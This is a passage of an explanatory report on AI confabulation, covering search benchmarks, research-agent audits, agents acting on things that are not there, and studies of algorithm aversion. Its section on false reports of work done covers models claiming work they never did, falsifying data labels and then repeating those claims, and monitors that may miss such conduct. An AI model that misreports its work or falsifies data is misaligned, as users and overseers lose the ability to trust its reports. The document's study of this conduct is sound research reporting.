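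Search also narrows the differences between models. Accuracy ranged from 16% to 76% on the memory questions but only from 60% to 84% on the search questions. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled these facts poorly but used search well. GPT-5 mini abstained on two thirds of the memory questions and answered most of the search questions, so search can turn abstentions into right answers as well as prevent wrong ones.

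*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to check statements rather than write them. Web search helped five models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family detect, locate and correct false statements, and reduced how often they were uncertain. The weaker models gained more, though some still did worse with search than the strongest did without it.

How much a search engine helps depends on how well the model uses it. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered almost the same share of questions correctly in the search and memory parts. Gemini 3 Pro did far better on the search questions while searching slightly less often. Google DeepMind reports that errors fell by 55% on the search part between the two models, and by 35% on the memory part. These figures count abstentions as errors, but wrong answers alone also fell more on the search part (by about half) than on the memory part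 (by 36%).

Even with search, the most reliable models were wrong in about one of every ten answers they gave. That is a large improvement on answering from memory alone, but a user who wants a single fact still needs to check it when the answer matters.

### Long answers with citations

Many people ask assistants for explanations rather than single facts, and a long answer contains many claims that could be wrong. HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests such answers. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assaulting a nurse, and the model has to explain whether a court would admit testimony that he spoke, the night before the assault, of going to visit his mother a thousand miles away. Half the research questions come from papers with more than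 1,000 citations, and half from papers with 5 to 30.

After the first answer, another model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation contains three answers. In law, research and medicine, the instructions require a citation wherever a claim relies on a source. Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of these subjects and sampled up to five claims per answer, so each model's rate in a subject is based on up to 1,500 claims. Their automatic checker looked for each cited source and read its text, including PDFs. A claim failed if its source did not exist as cited or did not fully support it.

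Coding answers rarely cite sources, so a judging model examined each of 600 answers in full. An answer failed if it tried to install or import something that did not exist, called a nonexistent function, or gave a real function an invented setting.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without search:

| Failure rate | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, with search |
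|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search cut the average failure rate by half for Opus 4.5 and by 29% for GPT-5.2. Both effects are large compared with the other differences Fan and colleagues measured. Without search, the failure rate was 79.5% for Haiku, the smallest Claude 4.5 model, and 60.0% for Opus, the largest. Turning on reasoning reduced GPT-5.2's rate by only 5 percentage points, from 58.8% to 53.8%, and adding search reduced it by another 15.6 points.

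Search had no detectable benefit for GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in coding. Both failure rates rose slightly, but differences of two or three points could easily be chance with samples of this size, so they are not good evidence that search did harm. GPT-5.2's failure rate in law varied between 25.7% and 33.5%, with no steady trend, when Fan and colleagues changed its reasoning effort. It also had less room to improve in law, where its failure rate without search was less than half its rate in research.

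Web search had sharply different effects on the two models' coding results. It cut GPT-5.2's failure rate in all four programming languages, most of all in Python, from 30.0% to 11.3%. Opus 4.5's rate rose from 23.3% to 32.0% in Elixir, the least widely used of the four, and changed little in the others. The comparison covers only web search, so it probably understates what a full coding agent could do. An agent that ran its code would have a better chance of catching an invented function than one that only searched documentation.

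### What search fixes and what it leaves

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report each type of failure separately. The two types overlap, because a source that does not exist cannot support anything. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall failure rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which does not support them:

| Per 100 research claims | Reference failures | Content-grounding failures | Real source, claim unsupported | Real source, claim supported |
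|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 both cited far fewer wrong or nonexistent sources when they could search. Search also halved the number of claims for which Opus 4.5 cited a real source that didn't support them, but that number barely changed for GPT-5.2, at 47 per 100 without search and 46 with it.

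The difference may come more from the sources each model cited than from how accurately it read them. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 cited many more encyclopaedic sources. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the search results. Fan and colleagues think this likely explains the gap in content-grounding failures. If they are right, a tool that opens PDFs should remove many of GPT-5.2's remaining errors, which would strengthen the case for agents.

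The failure rates depend on an automatic checker, but its mistakes are too few to explain the main results. The two students who checked claims by hand agreed on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of content judgements. The checker matched their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content judgements. Any single rate could therefore be several points too high or too low, but Opus 4.5's content-grounding failures fell by 54 points.

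A bigger problem is that HalluHard counts some true claims as failures. The checker fails a claim if the cited source supports only part of it, even if the rest is true and another source would confirm it. One wrong year in a legal citation counts as a reference failure. Fan and colleagues also required citations from models that couldn't look anything up, so the models had to reconstruct references from memory. Part of the improvement with search must therefore come from better citations, and the share of false statements may have fallen by less than the failure rates suggest. A litigant like Kotchka does need accurate citations, but search helped least in law.

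Failure rates in law, research and medicine rose as conversations continued, while those in coding fell, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower. Between 3.7% and 20.5% of the wrong references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had the highest rate (34 of 166). Fan and colleagues measured this repetition on research questions without search, so it is unclear how often an agent with search would repeat such errors.

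HalluHard's evidence on search comes from only two models. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their checker could not open the links it returned, and the open models they used had no built-in search. The FACTS results make it more likely that search helps models in general, but they concern short answers and do not test whether citations support claims.

### Newer models

All these comparisons use models from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published the same comparison for the leading models of late 2026. The closest evidence is OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the ones users had reported. OpenAI does not separate answers that used search from the rest, so the improvement could come from better knowledge,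 more caution or better searching.

The benefit has probably changed since 2025, but it is hard to tell in which direction. Newer models know more, which leaves fewer errors for search to prevent. Claude Fable 5.2 gave only 12 wrong answers per 100 questions from memory on AA-Omniscience, so search could prevent at most 12. But newer models may also search better, as Gemini 3 Pro did compared with its predecessor, and a model that can open PDFs could avoid many of the content-grounding failures that remained in HalluHard. Search should keep a clear advantage on events after a model's training ended.

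## The case that agents carry errors forward and add new ones

Searching the web lets a model guess less, but it also adds many searches, readings and decisions, and the model can make an error at any of them. An agent plans from its own record of what it has found, so a false entry can affect every later plan until it is removed. A legal research agent that misreads a judgment at its fifth step might spend the next forty looking for cases that agree with the misreading. An agent can also confabulate about its own work by reporting that it read a file or ran a test when it did not. On this view, giving a model longer and more independent work makes confabulation more likely and harder to notice.

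### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance at each step of making an error that it never corrects, and that the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such error in 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 1 - 0.364 = 0.636,$$

or 64%. A developer who cut the rate to 0.5% per step would bring this down to 22%. But if users then gave the agent tasks four times as long, the figure would return to 63%.

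The 2% rate counts only the errors that remain after correction. An agent that errs at 10% of its steps and later fixes four out of five errors has the same rate as one that errs at 2% of its steps and fixes none. How many errors an agent can fix depends partly on the kind of error. A program that calls a nonexistent function stops with an error message, whereas a misread date gives no warning.

It is less realistic to assume that errors are independent, because hard tasks produce more errors than easy ones and an early error can cause later ones. Even in ordinary conversation, models tested on HalluHard repeated up to a fifth of their wrong references. The table compares the independent case with two simple alternatives, each for a 50-step task.

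| Chance of an uncorrected error per step | Tasks with at least one error | Average errors per task |
|---|---|---|
| 2% at every step | 64% | 1.0 |
| 10% in a fifth of tasks, none in the rest | 20% | 1.0 |
| 2% until the first error, then 10% | 64% | 2.5 |

In the second row the average error rate is still 2%, but the errors are concentrated in a few tasks, and 80% of tasks have none. In the third row the first error is no more likely than before, so the share of tasks with errors stays at 64%, but those tasks contain many more errors.

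Some errors also never reach the user, because nothing in the final report depends on them. The arithmetic therefore shows why long tasks are risky, but not how often real agents fail. Measuring that requires an audit of everything an agent did during the task.

### Errors inside research runs

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited deep research agents from Google (Gemini), OpenAI, Perplexity, Alibaba (Qwen), xAI (Grok) and Salesforce on a set of 100 tasks called DeepHalluBench. Most of these products show some of their intermediate work on screen. The researchers compiled this visible work into logs of plans, searches and summaries, and split each log into single actions and claims.

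An automatic checker then compared each claim in the final report with the pages the agent had cited for it, and each intermediate claim with everything the agent had retrieved. If the cited pages did not support a claim but another retrieved page did, the claim counted as misattributed. If no retrieved page supported it, it counted as fabricated, even if it happened to be true.

| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Both together | Actions built on earlier confabulation |
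|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 22.0% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 22.1% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 22.8% | 1.8% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 27.7% | not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 32.0% | 0.9% |

Four of the six agents had almost the same total, with more than a fifth of their claims either unsupported or credited to the wrong page. On two standard collections of claims, the checker was right 95% of the time for general facts and 87% for scientific ones, so the smaller differences between agents may mean little. The checker was also instructed to accept a claim in ambiguous cases, so the agents' true error rates could be somewhat higher.

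These rates come from unusually hard tasks, so they don't show that a fifth of the claims in an everyday research report are unsupported. Zhan and colleagues ran two other agents on about 320 candidate tasks from three existing collections and kept the 75 on which those agents scored worst. They made the other 25 tasks impossible on purpose. The audit also didn't compare the agents with the same models answering from memory, so it shows that agents confabulate, but not that they do so more than plain chatbots.

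The last column shows that fewer than 2% of actions rested on an earlier confabulation, but misdirected actions can still add up because these agents take so many. The 20 other runs that two annotators checked by hand averaged about 155 actions each. At that length, a rate of 1.8% would mean almost three misdirected actions per run, and a rate of 0.2% would mean about one in every three runs.

Zhan and colleagues also traced chains of errors, linking a false claim to another that it implied, or to an action that relied on it. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. They take this as a sign that early fabrication makes later steps more vulnerable. However, an early error also has more later steps that could build on it. If errors occurred evenly throughout a run, and the chance of an error starting a chain were proportional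 to the number of steps left, 56% of chain-starting errors would fall in the first third anyway. The finding is a good reason to check an agent's early claims first, but weak evidence that early errors are worse in themselves.

Salesforce's agent, by contrast, made over 40% of its errors in the last third. The researchers suspect it loses coherence as the material accumulates.

The agents in this audit often failed to use better evidence that turned up later, which could have helped them recover from a bad start. They drew mostly on documents from early in the run, even when later ones were more relevant. They also tended to overlook points that only a few passages made. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large groups. Some of that gap would arise by chance, because a group counted as used if the agent drew on any of its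 passages, and large groups have more passages. Still, a correction that appears on a single page late in a search seems likely to go unused.

### Questions with no answer

Half the DeepHalluBench tasks were questions with either a single short answer or no answer. The researchers created the unanswerable ones by changing a detail, such as a date, in a solvable question so that no answer could meet all its conditions. They ran each question twice and gave credit if either attempt was right. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions. The third column subtracts the correct "no answer" reports from the total number of such reports, so it may be off by a question or two.

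| Agent | Answerable: right (of 25) | Answerable: reported no answer (of 25) | Unanswerable: reported no answer (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 4 | 13 | 8 |
| Qwen | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| Grok | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Salesforce | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Gemini never recognised an impossible question, but it reported finding no answer to seven questions that had one. Salesforce's agent rejected 80% of the impossible questions, the best result of the six, but it answered no question correctly. It rejected answerable questions just as often, so its high score reflects general caution rather than an ability to tell the two apart.

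Zhan and colleagues credit OpenAI and Perplexity with some ability to distinguish impossible questions from answerable ones. The figures do not support this for Perplexity, which reported finding no answer more often when an answer existed. OpenAI's agent did better on the impossible questions, but the difference, seven against four, is too small to be sure of. Qwen had the largest gap, at 18 against 12, and even that could be chance.

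The researchers call Salesforce's and Qwen's behaviour over-conservative. That seems harsh, because an agent that has failed to find an answer ought to admit it. The answerable questions came from BrowseComp, a collection of very difficult search tasks, and no agent got more than seven right. Gemini gave about 40 wrong answers to the 50 questions, while Salesforce's agent gave about 10. Someone relying on either agent would have learned very little, but Salesforce's would have misled them much less often.

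### When the sources or the question mislead

An agent that searches well can still find pages that contradict each other. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 254 questions for which a search engine returns conflicting or unhelpful results. Some involve two similar events, and others involve a fact that has changed over time. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google and up to 15 minutes per question averaged only 39% on a sample of them.

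Search cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 22.4% to 11.0%. Most of the loss was on questions the model could already answer without search. Accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, while it rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. For GPT-5, search raised accuracy from 37.8% to 63.8%.

The way the models got their search results may explain part of the contrast. The researchers pasted results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, whereas GPT-5 could run its own searches and try again. GPT-4.1, which they tested both ways, gained 5.5 percentage points with ChatGPT's built-in search and lost slightly with pasted results. They also tested GPT-5 after publishing the questions, and could not rule out that it had seen them. Even so, the findings suggest that bad search results do the most harm to models that cannot search again for better ones.

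Accuracy can fall without confabulation rising, because a model can also abstain when given confusing pages. Pham and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 left questions unanswered more often than the OpenAI models did.

More reasoning did not reliably help. On the hardest 111 questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7% at low reasoning effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high. The researchers suspect that a longer chain of reasoning gives misleading material more chances to influence the answer, but o3 got only three fewer questions right at high effort than at medium. These scores are better evidence that extra reasoning stops helping than that it does harm.

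False information can also come from the user, before the agent has taken any step. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested this in February 2026 with questions based on same-day BBC reports. In one case, authorities had confirmed that nine people had died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the researchers asked who the six survivors were. The article described the nine victims, and one wrong option repeated that description word for word. The correct option was that there was not enough information.

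On normal questions the four assistants in this test were right 88% to 96% of the time. On 100 questions with a false premise they did much worse:

| Assistant | Noticed the false premise | Chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time and scored barely above the 17% expected from random guessing. Claude noticed most of the false premises but often picked a wrong option anyway. In an ordinary conversation, the user would at least have seen Claude's objection, so the first column measures confabulation better than the second. Grok sometimes did the reverse, reaching the right answer without pointing out the mistake, which would leave the user's false belief in place.

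Suzgun and colleagues describe these results as suggestive. They cover four days of English-language news, and another model wrote the misleading questions, which may be trickier than the mistakes people make.

Their analysis of 1,497 errors on normal questions shows how a single wrong step spoils an answer. In 39% of cases, the assistant found nothing adequate. In another 33%, it answered from a page on the right subject but with different details. It misread the correct page in only 3%. For example, a BBC Hindi article put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, but a model answered from English-language pages that gave 10% to 12%. Such an answer can come with a real citation that fully supports it, so a reader who checks the citation will find nothing wrong.

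In the same experiment, accuracy on the US and Canadian questions fell by 31 to 46 percentage points when the researchers turned search off. Search introduces a new kind of error, choosing the wrong page, but on recent news it prevents far more errors than it adds.

### Acting on things that are not there

Agents that operate software can act on a confabulation. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts these actions by whether they contradict the task instructions, the record of earlier steps, or what is currently on the screen.

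In one case, an agent had to send two colleagues, Mike and Mark, separate messages about their passwords. After writing to Mike, it tried to open the conversation with Mark, but the click failed and the screen still showed Mike's. The agent carried on as if the click had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. In another case, an agent asked a colleague for the list of people at a meeting, and the colleague asked which department had organised it. The task did not include this information. DeepSeek's chat model replied that it was the engineering department, while Gemini 2.5 Flash asked the user.

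Agents rarely take the same path twice, which makes such failures hard to reproduce. The researchers therefore ran agents in six simulated workplaces and software environments, stopped them at moments when a confabulation was likely, and saved everything the agent could see. They gave each saved moment to a range of models and asked for the next action. A judging model classified each action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated.

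Between 26% and 44% of the actions were hallucinated, depending on the model. DeepSeek's reasoning model had the lowest rate, but it could not process some of the longest cases. Larger models did not always hallucinate less. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the rate was 42% at 7 billion parameters, 32% at 32 billion and 33% at 72 billion.

The models hallucinated most often when a user asked for something the software did not allow. They did so in 35% to 65% of these cases, for example by clicking a button that did not exist. When the record contained a failed action and an explicit error message, 7% to 40% of the next actions were still hallucinated. Pop-up advertisements fooled most models less than 3% of the time.

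Zhang and colleagues picked moments likely to prompt confabulation, so their figures are not rates per step. If an agent met such a moment once every 15 steps and hallucinated in 30% of them, it would average 2% per step, the rate in the calculation above. That rate doesn't account for errors the agent later corrects, which MIRAGE-Bench can't measure because it stops after a single action. An agent that wrote to the wrong person might notice on the next screen, but it would already have sent the password.

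The judging model agreed with human labels on only 76% of a sample, so a gap of a few points between two models is not meaningful. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, and current ones probably do better. A newer test supports this. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a message to the wrong party, in 18.8% of cases, and its successor GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. Not all of these outcomes began with a confabulation, but a confabulation can cause this kind of harm.

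### False reports of work done

A user who delegates a task usually sees only the agent's final message. If that message describes work the agent did not do, checking the facts in it may not reveal that.

The best-known test of this is in the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's August 2025 report on its tests of the model. OpenAI took a set of questions about charts, removed the charts, and measured how often a model answered as if it could see them. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, did so 87% of the time, and the reasoning version of GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. When web browsing tools were broken, o3 gave misleading answers 61% of the time and GPT-5 did so 11% of the time. On coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not overcome, the rates were 47% for o3 and 17% for GPT-5.

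OpenAI calls all of these answers deception, meaning that they misrepresent the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the model intends to mislead. OpenAI's explanation is that if the grader cannot tell whether a model did the work, a convincing false report earns the same reward as a true one. Kalai and colleagues give a similar explanation for guessing on tests. To discourage false reports, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this.

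The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 is some of the better evidence that rewards affect confabulation, because the developer changed the rewards and the behaviour changed too. The models also differed in other ways, so the training may not explain all of the improvement. The training included broken tools and missing images, which also appear in the tests, so the improvement could be smaller on less familiar obstacles.

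In ordinary use the problem was much rarer. An automatic monitor of the models' written reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's in a representative set of conversations. At ChatGPT's scale, 2.1% is still a very large number of responses.

Developers have kept finding new kinds of agent error. OpenAI found GPT-5.1 Thinking using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, and the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking includes a test for this behavior.

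The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports further progress. OpenAI chose coding tasks likely to make a model claim actions, checks or background work that never happened. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra.

OpenAI also replayed about 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff, with each model writing a new final turn. A monitor flagged 13.6% of Astra's turns for minor or moderate misbehaviour, compared with 19.5% of Sol's. Typical minor cases were overstated confidence and premature claims of success. But the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misconduct. Astra's lower rate may therefore partly reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

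Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the Astra card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. That makes it harder to judge how large the improvement is, although results improved on every test of false reporting in the card.

Some false reports look more like ordinary deception than confabulation. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, gave it a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When a person asked about the labels afterwards, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims. In another 20,000 runs, Apollo's instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing, which suggests that it had not merely been filling gaps in the earlier runs.

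## The case that people abandon AI after seeing it fail

Users notice only some of the errors that chatbots and agents make. One influential view is that they overreact to the ones they do notice. On this view, people lose more trust in an AI system than in a person who makes the same error, so they give up a good system for a human who does the job worse. If so, greater accuracy would not be enough to keep users, because even a very accurate assistant eventually makes a mistake that its user sees.

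*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), the paper that named people's tendency to abandon algorithms after seeing them fail, reported five experiments. The algorithm in them was a simple statistical model, not a chatbot.

### Betting on a model or on a person

In the first experiment, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as admissions officers. They read real applicants' test scores, work experience and interview ratings, and predicted how each applicant had ranked against classmates on a measure of later success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. First, some participants made 15 practice forecasts, some watched the model make 15, some did both, and some did neither. The true answer appeared after each forecast. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, earning $1 for each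 forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model was more accurate than the participants who competed with it, missing by 23 percentiles on average compared with their 27. Yet people who had seen the model's predictions and errors were much less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors did not make participants significantly less willing to bet on themselves.

The result held when 354 new participants chose between the model and a stranger from the first experiment, so injured pride does not explain it. It also held in two online experiments, with 1,446 participants, on ranking US states by number of airline passengers, a task on which people made nearly twice as much error as the model. Across all five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human perform saw the model do better, but they were among the people least likely to choose it.

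Confidence ratings followed a similar pattern. Seeing the model perform lowered participants' confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this, but seeing the human perform significantly lowered confidence in the human in only one.

### Why a machine's error might count for more

A common explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect and humans to make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues tested one version, in which people choose a human because they think a human is more likely to make an exactly right forecast. Participants instead thought the model was more likely to do so. In the larger airline experiment, even among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

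The participants' other beliefs suggest that they expected machines to be consistent. They rated the model as better at weighing information the same way each time and at avoiding obvious mistakes, and humans as better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this can expect a person to correct an error, but will expect a machine to repeat it. These ratings were exploratory and do not show that the beliefs caused the participants' choices.

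Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found more support for this explanation in four experiments. People who learned of an AI system's error thought worse of other AI systems, and they generalised less from one person's error to other people. The researchers think this is largely because people believe AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. Some of this generalisation is reasonable for chatbots, since all of them confabulate, but their error rates differ too much for users to infer much about one product from another's failure.

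### The same bad advice from a computer and a human

The humans and the model in the forecasting experiments made different errors. Prahl and Van Swol (2017), in *Understanding algorithm aversion*, made a closer comparison by giving people the same bad advice from either a computer or a person. They asked 160 undergraduates to make 14 forecasts for scheduling operating rooms. Some students received advice from an "advanced computer system" and others from a person who had managed operating rooms. The advice was good until the seventh trial, according to a press release, *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016).

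The students trusted both advisers equally at first. After the bad advice, use of the computer's advice fell from 70% to less than 45%, while use of the human's fell by about 5%, as Quartz reported from an early version of the study.

Quartz treats these figures as how often students consulted the adviser. They may instead show how far students moved towards the advice, known as the weight of advice, which is how Prahl (2018) measures its use in *Mortal Versus Machine*, a dissertation that includes the study. Either way, the press release's claim that students stopped using the computer's advice is exaggerated, because the figure was still just under 45%. If that figure is a weight of advice, the computer had more influence after its error than advisers usually have in such experiments, where people typically move 30% to 35% of the way towards the advice.

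In Prahl's later experiments, people again judged automated advisers more harshly than human ones after bad advice. The effect was stronger when the automated adviser had replaced a human, and many employees and customers first encounter AI this way.

*Apologizing artificial intelligence* (2026) compared responses to errors by AI and human advisers in two experiments, according to a summary by the consulting firm OwnYourAI. Participants estimated weights, a task with right answers, or scored attractiveness, a matter of taste. An AI or a human expert gave them accurate advice and then made a large error. When the adviser apologised, the weight participants gave to its advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human.

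Reliance on the AI therefore fell by about a third more than reliance on the human did, but most of that fall would have happened with any adviser. The fall in stated confidence did not differ reliably between the two. The summary gives no figures for confidence, so there may have been a small difference, and the reliance figures are second-hand.

A plain apology from the AI did not significantly restore reliance or confidence. On the weight task, adding a reason increased reliance, and blaming the information fed into the AI helped more than admitting a limitation of the AI itself. Blaming the information also worked better for the AI than for the human expert. These results fit the idea that people see a machine's abilities as fixed and so take an admitted limitation as permanent. However, *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an experiment with 37 people, found that participants rated agents as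 more intelligent and likeable when the agents accepted blame than when they shifted it. People may give an AI that accepts blame higher ratings without relying on it more.

### How much of the drop is an overreaction

A loss of trust is an overreaction only if it leaves trust below what the system's accuracy justifies. The forecasting experiments allow a check because Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to estimate the model's accuracy and their own. In the first admissions experiment, the true rate of forecasts within 5 percentiles can also be calculated from average earnings, because each of the ten forecasts that came that close earned $1. The first two rows of the table come from that experiment and the last two from the larger airline experiment.

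| What participants estimated | Saw neither perform | Saw only the model | Saw both | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's forecasts within 5 percentiles | 47% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Own forecasts within 5 percentiles | 37% | 33% | 32% | 14% |
| States the model would rank exactly right, of 50 | 30 | 15 | 16 | 6 |
| States they would rank exactly right themselves, of 50 | 17 | 9 | 9 | 2 |

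People greatly overestimated the model at first. Seeing it err brought their estimates closer to the truth, but the estimates were still much too high, so by this measure the drop in trust was a partial correction. On average, people who saw both the model's performance and their own still believed, correctly, that the model was more accurate than they were.

The estimates also cast some doubt on the claim that people learn more from a machine's errors than from a human's. In the airline experiment, people who saw only the model's forecasts halved their estimate of how many states it would rank exactly right, and people who saw only their own forecasts also halved their estimate for themselves, from 17 to 8. The general confidence ratings showed a clearer difference between human and machine.

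People erred mainly in how they acted on their beliefs. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human bet on the human, especially if they had seen the model perform. Their reliance on the model therefore fell too far, even though they still overestimated its accuracy. The 2026 comparison points to a similar split between belief and action, because people's reliance on the AI fell more than their reliance on the human, but their stated confidence in the AI did not fall reliably more.

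Some of the reluctance to use the model also came from overconfidence. In one experiment, the researchers paid some participants for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the actual result, an easier target than the other participants had. Those with the easier target were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although their confidence in the model was no different.

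The effect was weaker where the model had a larger advantage. In the first admissions experiment, where people made 15% more error than the model, the published test results convert to a correlation of 0.38 between seeing both the human and the model perform and choosing the human (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). In the larger airline experiment, where people made 90% more error, the correlation was 0.15. The tasks and participants differed in other ways too, but people may well be more forgiving of a machine that is clearly much better than they are.

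### When a dip becomes a collapse

People probably lose more trust in any adviser after a more serious error, but severity does not seem to widen the gap between their trust in machines and in people. *To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) analysed the reactions of 709 people to a story in which an algorithm or a human wrongly turned a man down for a job or a mortgage. The difference in reactions to the algorithm and the human was about the same whether the consequences were mild or severe. The kind of task may matter more. In the 2026 experiments, an AI's error reduced people's reliance on it more for estimating weights than for scoring attractiveness, perhaps because people expect a machine to do well where there is a right answer.

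The effect of an error's timing is harder to assess. If people simply keep a running tally of right and wrong answers, an early error should damage trust more than a later one. In *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, Leffrang, Bösch and Müller had 87 participants run flood defences along a river and forecast its level over ten rounds. Some believed their advice came from an algorithm, others from a human expert. The advice in the first round was so bad that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, but the advice in later rounds was good.

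The algorithm's advice did not lose more weight than the expert's after the error. By the last round, the weight participants gave the algorithm had risen by about 0.3 more than the weight they gave the expert. This is nearly the reverse of what Prahl and Van Swol found, but timing may not be the reason. Leffrang and colleagues also showed participants the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so they could see that the first forecast was unusually bad.

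Their sample was also small. The estimated difference just after the error was close to zero, but with a margin of about 0.27 either way, so the true difference could be twice the 0.11 in the 2026 comparison. The evidence for faster recovery is stronger but still borderline.

Repeated errors do more lasting damage to trust. In a University of Michigan experiment, 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes and then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better. After three mistakes, none of these responses fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (2023). The experiment had no human co-worker for comparison, so it does not show that people judge robots more harshly than humans for repeated errors. A lasting loss of trust may also be rational,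 since three mistakes in one session are good evidence that a robot is unreliable.

*Trust repair strategies in conversational search* (2026), a University of Strathclyde thesis, looks for the point at which trust collapses. Its three experiments used a prototype financial services chatbot and varied how often it erred and whether it got facts wrong, misunderstood the user or answered late. The thesis reports thresholds of tolerance for these errors and proposes a "Dual Threshold Model of Collapse". It also finds that empathy and personalised content protect trust against minor failures. Neither is evidence of accuracy, so they could leave customers trusting the chatbot too much.

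Such thresholds are unlikely to carry over from one product to another. People will probably tolerate more errors when mistakes do little harm, when they expected little, or when the alternative is worse. A litigant who has paid a penalty for citing one invented case may reasonably stop using the tool after that single error.

### Anger and blame

Studies of emotion disagree about whether people react worse to errors by machines than to errors by humans. *Why human mistakes hurt more?* (Qin, Zhou and Zhong, 2025) reports an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the error was minor or severe. The difference was greatest among people who thought AI had less "experience" than humans. In research on how people perceive minds, "experience" usually means the capacity to feel.

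In contrast, Renier and colleagues found that participants felt more negative about an algorithm's error than about a human's, and accepted it less. But they also blamed the algorithm less, held it less accountable and forgave it less. Blame and forgiveness may not seem to apply to a program, so low forgiveness need not mean that participants held a grudge.

Neither result shows much about whether people would abandon the system. Someone can be furious with a doctor and still go back, or calmly delete an app after one failure. Renier and colleagues found that people were more inclined to act after an algorithm's error than after a person's, but the comparison was uneven because the options included ceasing to use the algorithm in one case and firing the person in the other. A reader who trusted both equally might think one wrongful rejection justified switching off a program but not firing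 someone.

People penalise human advisers too. In the course-planning experiment by Kim and colleagues, visible errors lowered trust in the human adviser, and an AI that caught the errors gained no trust for doing so. The AI itself made no errors, so the experiment does not show whether people would have penalised the human or the AI more harshly for the same error.

### From forecasts to chatbots

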